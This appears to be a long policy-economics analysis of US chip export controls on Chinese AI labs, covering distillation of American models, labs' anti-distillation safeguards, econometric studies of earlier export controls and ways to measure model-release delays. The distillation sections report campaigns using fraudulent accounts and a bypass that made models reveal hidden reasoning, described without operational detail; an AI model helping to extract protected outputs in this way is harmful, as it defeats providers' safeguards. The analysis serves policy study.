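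Chinese labs can also copy American ones. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a lab that copies still has to work out which details matter and then train its model, while the leader keeps improving. American labs also publish less than they used to, so Chinese labs probably give away more methods than they get from American labs.

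Efficiency weakens controls that aim to keep China below a fixed level of capability. If a model good enough for a certain military task takes less compute every year, a small stock of chips will eventually be enough. But Jake Sullivan wanted to preserve a relative lead, and methods available to both sides don't change that lead.

Whether the controls delayed a Chinese lab depends on how it compares with the same lab without them. Suppose the controls left it with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had. To cause no delay, they must also have made it four times as efficient as it would have been. Methods it would have found anyway do not make up for the missing chips, because it could have used those methods on the larger number of chips too.

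### How distillation works

Distillation helps only a lab that is behind. The lab sends a stronger model many prompts, such as programming tasks, and collects the answers, along with the reasoning steps if it can get them. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the remaining ones, token by token. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

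Distillation, as first published in 2015, taught a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data. It notes that American labs do the same with their own models every day.

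The stronger model needed a lot of compute in training to produce good answers, while the student only has to learn to reproduce them. Distillation by a rival doesn't make the American lab's own model improve any faster. If distillation were worth another factor of three to the Chinese lab in the table, its total would rise from 3 to 9 while the American lab stayed at 30. The ratio would fall to 3.3, and the American lab's lead would shrink to ten months and stay there as long as the Chinese lab could keep distilling.

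Distillation also lets a lab use American chips without importing or renting them, since the stronger model generates its answers in an American company's data centre. Interconnects argues that getting around an access ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Training on the answers takes little compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on 400 billion tokens of answers in about eight days on 1,000 H100s.

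A student model has trouble overtaking its teacher through distillation, because it has no better answers than the teacher's to learn from. Interconnects notes an exception in Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus, and suggests this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. Outside labs could not have learned from those versions.

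Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, also limits how far distillation can make up for fewer chips. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts at a task. A stronger model's attempts cannot replace them, so a lab needs its own chips for this stage.

Distillation also transfers some skills better than others. Epoch AI compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 94% and 62%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would earn about 25%. Small models seem to learn problem-solving methods more easily than broad knowledge.

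Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation gives a several-fold gain across many kinds of task. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so its gain from distillation was at most sixfold.

The measured lags lead to a similar estimate. At the start of 2025, Chinese models trailed by about 8.4-fold in training compute but only seven months in capability. At 4.2-fold growth a year, seven months accounts for a factor of about 2.3, so efficiency and distillation together would have made up the remaining factor of about 3.6. The true figure is probably lower, because American methods also improved during those seven months and some Chinese labs train towards public benchmarks.

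### How much Chinese labs have distilled

The most detailed figures on distillation come from the companies that complain of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other data, in some cases to named staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

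Interconnects estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That is 1% to 3% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but it is a lot for the later stages of training, where Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of Fable, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025.

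Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have mattered for V4. By its own assumptions, however, they contained 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The number of exchanges therefore doesn't show that they were unimportant. The content of the prompts is better evidence for Interconnects' view, because DeepSeek used some of them only to get politically safe answers to sensitive questions.

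The American government thinks distillation matters much more. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names six companies, Anthropic's three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most and could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training but not in the main run.

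An article on the legal site Just Security concludes more modestly that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The public evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. The advisory and Anthropic's post show that the labs collected a lot of data, but neither compares a Chinese model trained with that data to one trained without it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation and has long supported export controls. It argues that observers who don't know about distillation mistake its results for proof that the controls have failed. This version of the loophole argument is reasonable. But Anthropic also argues that chip limits restrict distillation itself, because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. That seems wrong given the arithmetic above, since the student model's share of the work takes a few days on a modest cluster.

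### How OpenAI and Anthropic began to block it

Anthropic's first safeguards, announced in February, mostly aimed to detect distillation. It built software to recognise suspicious patterns of use, shared what it learned with other labs and cloud companies, and tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers had often abused. One network of resellers had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

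American labs then began to protect their models' reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answers, generally by hiding it from users. Distillers found ways to make the models reveal it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July. OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw and tightened its sign-up controls. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the campaign but published no evidence. OpenAI's own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, says only that the activity was "consistent with" distillation.

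Anthropic partly closed a similar route by restricting how customers can change earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the restriction covers accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers with older accounts can still make such changes on the four models.

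In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, an equivalent range. Anthropic can only count the distillers it knows about, so the figure would miss any that had found a new way to get access. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that labs can buy conversations that other people have had with the models, which is much harder to stop.

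Still, The Business Times cites one person familiar with GLM-5.5 who blamed its delay partly on the safeguards, so they may have had some effect. Interconnects wrote in February that blocking distillation completely looked almost impossible. That may still be true, but a partial block could delay a follower by months. In the multiplication above, a Chinese lab that lost distillation entirely would go from ten months behind to nineteen with the same number of chips.

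### Did the controls cause the efficiency work?

If the controls pushed Chinese labs to find methods they would otherwise have missed, those gains offset some of the damage. V3 uses mixtures of experts and 8-bit training, but researchers had published work on the first by 2017 and on the second by 2022, and DeepSeek's report cites this earlier work. These methods save money for any lab, whatever chips it has. DeepSeek's work on hiding communication delays is easier to connect to the controls, because Nvidia gave the H800 slow links only to comply with the controls. But that work compensated for the slow links, and a lab with H100s would have needed it less.

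*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure such a response. It uses data from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, where developers copy, or "fork", a project's repository to build on it. The paper counts each repository's weekly forks in the five weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It then compares the change in forks attributed to China with the change in forks attributed to the United States, and does the same for repositories unrelated to language models.

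After the events, weekly forks (copies) of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips. Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on saving compute after 2022, for example in compressing models and running them on small devices.

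The researchers describe these results as associations, and the design cannot support a causal claim. GitHub's records do not give a developer's country, so the researchers assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese series covers three-quarters of the day, including European working hours and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest would then add more forks to the Chinese series than to the American one, because the Chinese series is larger to begin with. The comparison with other repositories removes general growth in GitHub use but not growth in interest in language models.

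Other events also fell inside the windows. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's rules, and developers had good reason to copy language-model code then, with or without new controls. China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the October 2022 rules, so some increase would have followed as people returned to work. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chip factories, and it is not obvious why it would make Chinese developers turn to open models.

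The research result has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues sorted papers by words in their titles and abstracts, then tracked the gap between the number of Chinese and American papers on each topic, without dividing by each country's total output. If Chinese researchers published more AI papers on every topic, as the study's figures suggest, the gap on compute-saving topics would grow even if those topics' share of Chinese research did not. Many of the methods counted, such as cheap ways to adapt an existing model, also became popular worldwide in these years because they save money.

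Forks and papers are also weak evidence about the models that labs release. A developer who copies a repository may never use it, and a paper on compressing models is little help in estimating how many chips Moonshot or DeepSeek saved. Economists studying earlier controls could use patents and company research spending, which are at least closer to what a firm invests and invents. To show that the controls prompted innovation that offset part of the harm they caused, someone would have to find a method that a Chinese lab developed because it was short of chips, and estimate how much compute the method saved in a model that the lab released.

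## How economists have measured earlier export controls

Economists who study older export controls can use customs records, tax data, company accounts and patents. They cannot observe what would have happened to the affected firms or products without a control, so most of them estimate this from firms or products that the control did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. Jin and colleagues used a version of this method to compare Chinese and American copying of language-model software.

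### Comparing two groups before and after a rule

Suppose a rule cuts some firms off from an imported part. Over the next two years, their patents rise from 10 a year to 16, while patents at similar firms that never used the part rise from 10 a year to 12. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 6 minus 2, or 4 extra patents a year. Without the comparison firms, the estimate would be 6.

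The estimate is right only if the affected firms would also have gained 2 without the rule. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the rule. In an event study, they calculate the gap between the groups in every year and see when it changes. The table shows two versions of the example, with the rule taking effect after year 3.

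| Year | Unaffected firms | Affected firms, version A | Gap in A | Affected firms, version B | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The two versions are identical from year 3 to year 5, and the method gives an effect of 4 patents in both. In version A, the gap between the affected firms and the others opens only after the rule, so 4 is a sensible estimate. In version B, the affected firms were already gaining on the others by two patents a year before the rule, so the rule probably did nothing.

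A flat gap before the rule is reassuring, but with few firms or noisy data, an event study can miss a real difference in trends. Something else may also have happened to the affected firms in the same year as the rule.

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang (2025), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. This increase doesn't show that the listing led Huawei to spend more, because spending was already growing by about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018, and growth slowed to about 12% a year afterwards. To find out whether the listing caused the slowdown, one would need to compare Huawei with a similar company that was not listed, and Huawei has no close match.

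### A product list that officials shortened

The best comparison group in this literature is a set of 18 product categories that US officials proposed to control and then dropped. The Bureau of Industry and Security included them in a July 2006 draft rule that covered 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses exported to China. After public comments and a review, it issued a final rule in June 2007 covering the other 59. Under the final rule, an exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that one of these products would go to a military user in China.

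Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59. They joined customs records to a national survey of manufacturers and to China's patent register, and followed about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013. Their regression is the two-group example with more adjustments:

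*y*(f,c,t) = *β* × Treat(f) × Post(t) + *θ*(f) + *θ*(c,t) + *X*(f) × *δ*(t) + *ε*(f,c,t)

- *y* is the outcome, such as patent applications, for firm f in county c in year t.
- Treat is 1 for affected firms and 0 for comparison firms, and Post is 1 from 2007 onwards. Their product is 1 only for affected firms after the rule, so *β* is the estimated effect, like the 4 in the example.
- *θ*(f) is the firm's own usual level, and *θ*(c,t) absorbs whatever happened to all firms in a county that year, such as a new local subsidy.
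- *X*(f) × *δ*(t) lets firms that were growing or inventing quickly before 2007 follow a different path from the rest.
- *ε* is whatever remains unexplained.

The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their purchases of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and the number of inventors named on those applications by 30.4%. The event study shows no divergence in research or patenting before 2007. Research jumped within two years of the rule, and patenting stayed higher for at least six years. Private firms account for most of the increase. But the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms.

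The firms also patented more outside the controlled technologies. Patents on the controlled technologies rose by 65.1% and all other patents by 41.6%. Total patents rose by only 41.3%, less than either group, which would be impossible with ordinary percentages. The figures are approximate because many firms file no patents in a given year, so Liu and colleagues used a function that behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros, then converted the results back into percentages.

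The Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms responded in a more focused way. Their patents related to the controlled products rose by 361%, while their other patents barely changed. The increase was 0.07 patents per supplier per year, from a base of about 0.02 (one patent a year for every fifty suppliers). Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Some of these companies may have become suppliers because they had learned to make the restricted goods, in which case the estimate would mix cause and effect.

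The study's choice of firms is another weakness. The affected firms had by definition bought a controlled product at least once before 2007, and the comparison firms never had. A firm that bought a specialised machine in 2005 and needed no other would count towards the fall in imports with or without the rule. This could exaggerate the 89.5% figure, although the controlled products' share of all Chinese imports from the United States did shrink after 2007.

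Officials' choice of which 18 products to drop was also not random, because they considered each product's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Electrical machinery was the largest group among the products they kept, while ordinary machinery and optical and surgical instruments were the largest among those they dropped. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011. Part of the rise in patents may therefore come from a boom in electronics patenting that would have happened anyway.

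Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by pairing each affected firm with one that had a similar size, research record and growth before 2007, taking account of its industry. Patenting still rose. The evidence is weaker for research spending, which also rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant and could plausibly be due to chance.

### Companies on the Entity List

Most other studies look at the Entity List, the register of named organisations that includes Z.ai. Officials refuse export licences by default for most Chinese companies on it. The United States had listed only a few dozen Chinese organisations by 2010, and about 1,100 were on the list by January 2026.

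*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listed firms produced fewer and weaker patents. Cao and colleagues identified 182 listed companies in an international patent database and concentrated on those that joined the list between 2013 and 2019. They matched each with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent history, then weighted the comparison firms to make the two groups more alike. After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. The estimated loss was 14.0% when each patent was weighted by its citations from later patents within three years. In high-technology fields, the decline became clear about two years after listing.

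Cao and colleagues attribute the decline in patents to the loss of American partners. After being listed, firms worked with fewer American inventors, and the decline came from firms that had worked with Americans before. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents overall. The first version of the paper attributed the decline "entirely" to firms with American partners, but the revised version (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) attributed it "primarily" to them. Firms with the largest stocks of earlier patents saw a smaller decline.

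Companies join the list in different years, which creates a problem for these studies that does not arise with the 2007 rule. Suppose one firm joins in 2018 and its patents fall steadily from then on, and another joins in 2020. A standard regression will partly use the 2018 firm as a comparison for the 2020 firm. Because the 2018 firm is still declining, the 2020 firm's decline will look smaller than it is. Economists call these "forbidden comparisons", and newer methods avoid them by comparing listed firms only with firms that never joined the list or have not joined yet. Cao and colleagues tried one such method and got similar results.

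Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about innovation in *Export controls and innovation performance*. They also matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones, and found that listing stimulated innovation. The effect was significant for firms that depended heavily on American imports and for those that sold only within China. It spread to other firms in the same industries, while innovation fell among the US suppliers.

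Hayakawa and Yang doubt that firms do more research after being listed under US export controls. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and found that listed firms' research spending did not change significantly, while their total assets fell by about 6%. Several earlier studies had measured research as a share of assets, which can rise even when research spending does not. For example, if a firm keeps spending 6 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the share rises from 6% to 6.4%.

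Hayakawa and Yang also found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, mainly among firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of refusal. Firms whose applications were judged case by case built up their inventories instead. Both the subsidies and the stockpiles may have let firms continue their research. Their finding that assets fell is fragile, because the fall disappeared when they switched to one of the newer methods for analysing firms listed at different times.

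Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found much greater harm. Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its total assets by 36% on average over five years. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. But only companies listed before 2020 had been on the list for five years, so part of this increase may reflect which firms remained in the data. Listing had no significant effect on measures of solvency.

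Albertson and colleagues began with 1,227 Chinese names on the list and found enough financial data for 149. They required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded firms that collapsed quickly, so their finding of no effect on solvency is weak evidence about how many firms went out of business. The study may, however, overstate revenue losses, because firms that moved their business into new, unlisted companies would show a collapse in sales even though the business continued. The researchers could not observe such moves.

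### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the five studies of Chinese firms.

| Study | What the United States restricted | Comparison group | Years of data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 types of product | Importers of 18 dropped products | 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Named firms | Matched firms in the same sector | 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
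| Anwar and colleagues | Named firms | Matched unlisted firms | 1997–2021 | More innovation |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Named firms | Matched companies on the stock exchange | 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Named firms | Similar unlisted firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |

The studies by Liu and Cao contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. The 2007 rule stopped shipments of particular goods, and a Chinese firm could respond by developing the goods itself or asking a local supplier to. A listing also deters American engineers who may have been inventing with the firm. Cao and colleagues found that patents fell where such partnerships had existed and rose where they had not, which is consistent with the loss of goods encouraging research and the loss of collaborators damaging it. Anwar's result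 for firms that depended on American imports is also consistent with this explanation.

The choice of comparison group matters because officials do not pick firms at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive firms and those with larger subsidies were more likely to be listed. Matching can correct for differences that appear in company accounts, but not for information that officials had and researchers lack, such as a military contract that would have brought the firm money and engineers.

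A listing can also affect the comparison firms. Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patents at unlisted Chinese firms in the same technology fields, so a comparison with those firms will understate the damage. For revenue, the comparison may overstate the loss. If a listed firm's sales fall from 100 to 80 and its unlisted Chinese rival picks up some of its customers and grows from 100 to 110, difference-in-differences gives a loss of 30, though the two firms together have lost only 10. Albertson and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to unlisted firms. If so, their 58% estimate reflects the effect on the listed companies more than the effect on Chinese industry.

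Some of the remaining differences between studies come from the periods they cover. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied listed companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly by lowering the quality of imported inputs and reducing research budgets, but led firms to spend more on research in the longer term. Hayakawa and Yang followed firms for only a year after listing, and might have found such an increase over a longer period. Their estimate of a 6% fall in assets also covers only that first year, whereas the 36% fall that Albertson and colleagues found is an average over five years.

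Finally, the studies measured innovation differently. Liu and colleagues included utility patents, which protect smaller technical improvements, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. A firm that responded to a shortage with many small adaptations would look more inventive in the first study than in the second. Hayakawa and Yang preferred research spending to patents because firms can adjust spending quickly, while patents take time.

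The best-supported finding in these studies is that firms cut off from particular imports try harder to invent. Economists still disagree about whether being on the Entity List makes companies innovate more or less, and the effect probably depends on how much a company relied on American partners.

### Trade in chips and chipmaking machines

The studies of firms mostly cover controls that preceded the October 2022 chip rules or were separate from them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the chip rules directly. It uses monthly exports of 32 semiconductor-related products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024, and covers four rounds of American rules, which took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November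 2023.

They added a third comparison to the usual two. Suppose that American exports of a controlled chip to China fall by 30%, while exports of the same chip to other countries fall by 5%. The difference is 25 points, but some of it could come from a general slump in Chinese demand. So one also looks at products that the rules left alone. If exports of those fell by 6% to China and 2% elsewhere, the slump accounts for 4 points, and the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 21%. In the notation of the paper, the effect is the coefficient *β* on

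Post(t) × China(d) × Controlled(p),

which is 1 only for a controlled product p going to China in a month t after the rule. The regression also absorbs anything constant about trade in that product between a pair of countries, anything that affected the exporter's supply of it in a given month, and anything that affected all trade between the two countries that month.

Bonnet and colleagues estimated that US chip exports to China fell by about 21%, a result that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. When they looked only at months with some exports, the fall was about 36% and clearly significant. They found no significant change in US exports of chipmaking equipment, but other countries' exports of such equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. Equipment exports rose by 139% from the European Union, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan.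 Taiwan was the exception, with equipment exports down by 38% and chip exports by 26%.

The 21% fall in US chip exports is a poor measure of how many AI chips the rules kept out of China. Customs categories are broad, and the study counted 11 of its 13 chip categories as controlled, although most ordinary chips in them could still be exported freely. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would be expected to cause the same fall. That is hard to reconcile with a near-ban on the best AI chips unless those chips are a small part of each category. In addition, Nvidia's chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, and those shipped directly from there to China don't appear in US export statistics. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports may therefore be a better guide to AI chips than the US figure.

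Beijing was paying for new chip factories in these years, so Chinese demand for the controlled machines might have grown faster than demand for other products even without American rules. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the increase in equipment exports shrank from 66% to about 37% but remained clearly significant. The event study shows no divergence before the rules and a strong increase after about eight months.

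Fear of future rules probably explains much of the remaining increase. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits on equipment during 2023, which gave Chinese firms reason to buy before those limits took effect. The American rules did prompt Chinese firms to buy from elsewhere, but the firms would likely have made some of those purchases later anyway. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether a slump followed.

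Controls that many governments impose together seem to reduce trade more. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that Russian imports of banned products fell by 55% after Western countries restricted exports to Russia in 2022. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that even the equipment and chip exporters whose sales to China rose or held steady largely stopped selling controlled products to Russia. A war and a broad set of sanctions caused these declines, so they show only the most that coordination can achieve.

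*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), found that US suppliers also lost $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to some Chinese firms that the rules did not name, and did not find replacement customers within three years. But the Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. More American companies now face this risk, because the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper.

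In 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Alfaro and colleagues (2025), whose results Albertson and colleagues summarise, found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in the industries that depend on these metals. This supports the idea that shortages encourage invention. But a leading chipmaker is much harder to replace than a supply of metal, because companies can open mines elsewhere or redesign products to use less of the metal.

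### From patents and sales to technical progress

A firm can do more research after an export control and still progress more slowly. Suppose a firm buys a component abroad and its engineers work on improving the finished product. When the rule cuts off the component, half of them switch to designing a replacement. The firm hires more people, spends more on research and files more patents, but its product improves more slowly than before. The increases that Liu and colleagues found are consistent with either this or a real acceleration.

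To check whether firms were just copying foreign technology, Liu and colleagues counted only invention patents that the Chinese authorities later granted, which by law must be new by world standards. The increase in patents remained. However, a firm can patent a new way of making something that others already sell. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technological upgrading or large gains in productivity. The firms' lower sales suggest that the research had not paid off commercially by 2013. Similarly, Xiong and Chen find that patenting by Chinese high-tech firms surged under more recent controls, while the firms' economic returns and technical independence remained limited.

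Citations are used to separate important patents from trivial ones, but *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) points out that citations in Chinese patents favour Chinese-language papers and are sparse before 2010. Cao and colleagues avoided some of this trouble by measuring quality only from patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system. But a company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to file patents abroad, so part of the 14.0% loss in quality-adjusted patents could reflect lost markets rather than worse engineering.

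Sales are an even less direct measure of technology. A listed firm can lose most of its revenue because customers fear trouble with Washington, even though its engineers work as well as before. Over time, lower revenue reduces what a firm can spend on research unless the state makes up the difference, which Hayakawa and Yang found it partly did.

Trade flows are the best of these measures for checking whether a rule kept a product out, and the data are available monthly. But they show only that a product crossed a border. The machines China bought in 2023 might have gone straight into production or been stored in case of later rules, and the customs data would be the same either way.

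None of these measures is in units of time. Cao and colleagues found a 9.9% shortfall in patents. If patenting at comparable firms were growing by 20% a year, that shortfall would equal about seven months of growth; at 5% a year, it would equal more than two years. Neither figure would show when a firm could first make a particular product, which is the date needed to measure a delay.

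## How a delay in model releases could be measured

Release dates could in principle show a delay directly because, unlike patents and sales, they are in units of time. But a difference-in-differences study needs many firms, including some that the rule did not affect, and a normal period before the rule began. Chinese AI development offers very little of any of these.

### Why the usual methods fit badly

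China has about seven leading labs, and most of them release one or two major models a year. Even with about 10,000 firms to study, Liu and colleagues write that credible comparison groups are hard to construct, because export controls usually cover a narrow set of specialised products. For comparison, they used the 18 products that officials had dropped from the 2007 list. No similar group exists within China for the chip rules of October 2022, because they applied to every company there at the same time. A comparison lab therefore has to come from another country, where it has different investors and customers.

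The timing of those rules is also a problem, because ChatGPT came out weeks later and drew money and engineers into language models everywhere. A study that compares Chinese labs before and after that autumn would mix ChatGPT's effect with that of the rules. It would also have almost no data from before the rules, because most of the labs had not yet released a large model.

Firms also prepare for rules they expect. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) appeared days before Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres, when companies already feared new limits on remote access. Suppose a lab usually buys 1,000 chips a month, buys 4,000 in the last month before a rule, and then buys none for three months. A study of those three months would find a collapse in purchases but no effect on models. The lab would end the third month with as many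 chips as if it had kept buying 1,000 a month, and would fall short only from the fourth month.

Chinese and American labs also learn from each other, so neither group can serve as an unaffected comparison for the other. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers had widely adopted American open models, and American developers Chinese ones. If the controls delayed Chinese models by three months, and American models by one because American labs had fewer Chinese methods to borrow, comparing them would show a delay of only two months. The comparison can also overstate the delay. Nvidia can sell chips it is barred from shipping to China to American customers, whose models then arrive sooner, which would look like a Chinese delay in the comparison.

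### Release intervals before and after a rule

The simplest design compares the average time between major model releases before and after a rule. It needs only public release dates and a fixed definition of a major model, but it cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

Averaging only the finished intervals between releases can hide a delay. Suppose four labs normally release a model every six months. After a new export rule, three of them take five, six and five months, and the fourth has released nothing after eleven. The finished intervals average 5.3 months, so the labs seem to have sped up, although one is already five months late. Survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoid this error by recording the fourth interval as "at least eleven months". In early December 2026, for example, Moonshot's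 wait since Kimi K3 would be recorded as "at least four months".

These models estimate the chance that a lab releases a major model in a given month if it has not done so yet. A common form is

*h*(*s*) = *h*₀(*s*) × e^(*β* × Post),

where *s* is the number of months since the lab's last major model, *h*₀(*s*) is the usual chance of a release at that point, and Post is 1 after the rule and 0 before it. If *β* is −0.29, the rule cuts the monthly chance by a quarter. A lab with a steady one-in-six chance each month would go from an average interval of six months to one of eight.

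This design misses any lab that releases on schedule by making its model smaller, which is probably the more common response to a shortage that a lab foresees. The result also depends on which models count as major. DeepSeek's longest gap between major releases was fifteen months by one count and less than five months by another.

### How many releases it would take

A study with too few releases will usually miss a real delay. The number of intervals needed on each side of the rule is roughly

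*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the delay to be detected and *σ* is the standard deviation of the intervals, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which gives a 5% chance of finding a delay when there is none. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a delay of *δ* if there is one.

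If a lab's release intervals average six months with a standard deviation of two months, and a rule lengthens each interval by two months, then *n* = 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 4, or about 16 intervals both before and after the rule. Sixteen intervals take eight years before the rule and, if the delay is real, almost eleven years after it. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, will not have eight years of releases until 2031.

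Real intervals are much less regular than that. The 21 intervals since 2023 at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent average 6.4 months, with a standard deviation of 4.2 months.

| Delay to detect | Intervals needed on each side, if they vary by 2 months | If they vary by 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63 | 277 |
| 2 months | 16 | 70 |
| 4 months | 4 | 18 |
| 6 months | 2 | 8 |

The formula is too optimistic in the bottom rows, where there are too few intervals to estimate the usual variation well. A two-month delay is too short to detect with real data, but a six-month delay, which Moonshot expects if it loses all its overseas compute, might still be detectable.

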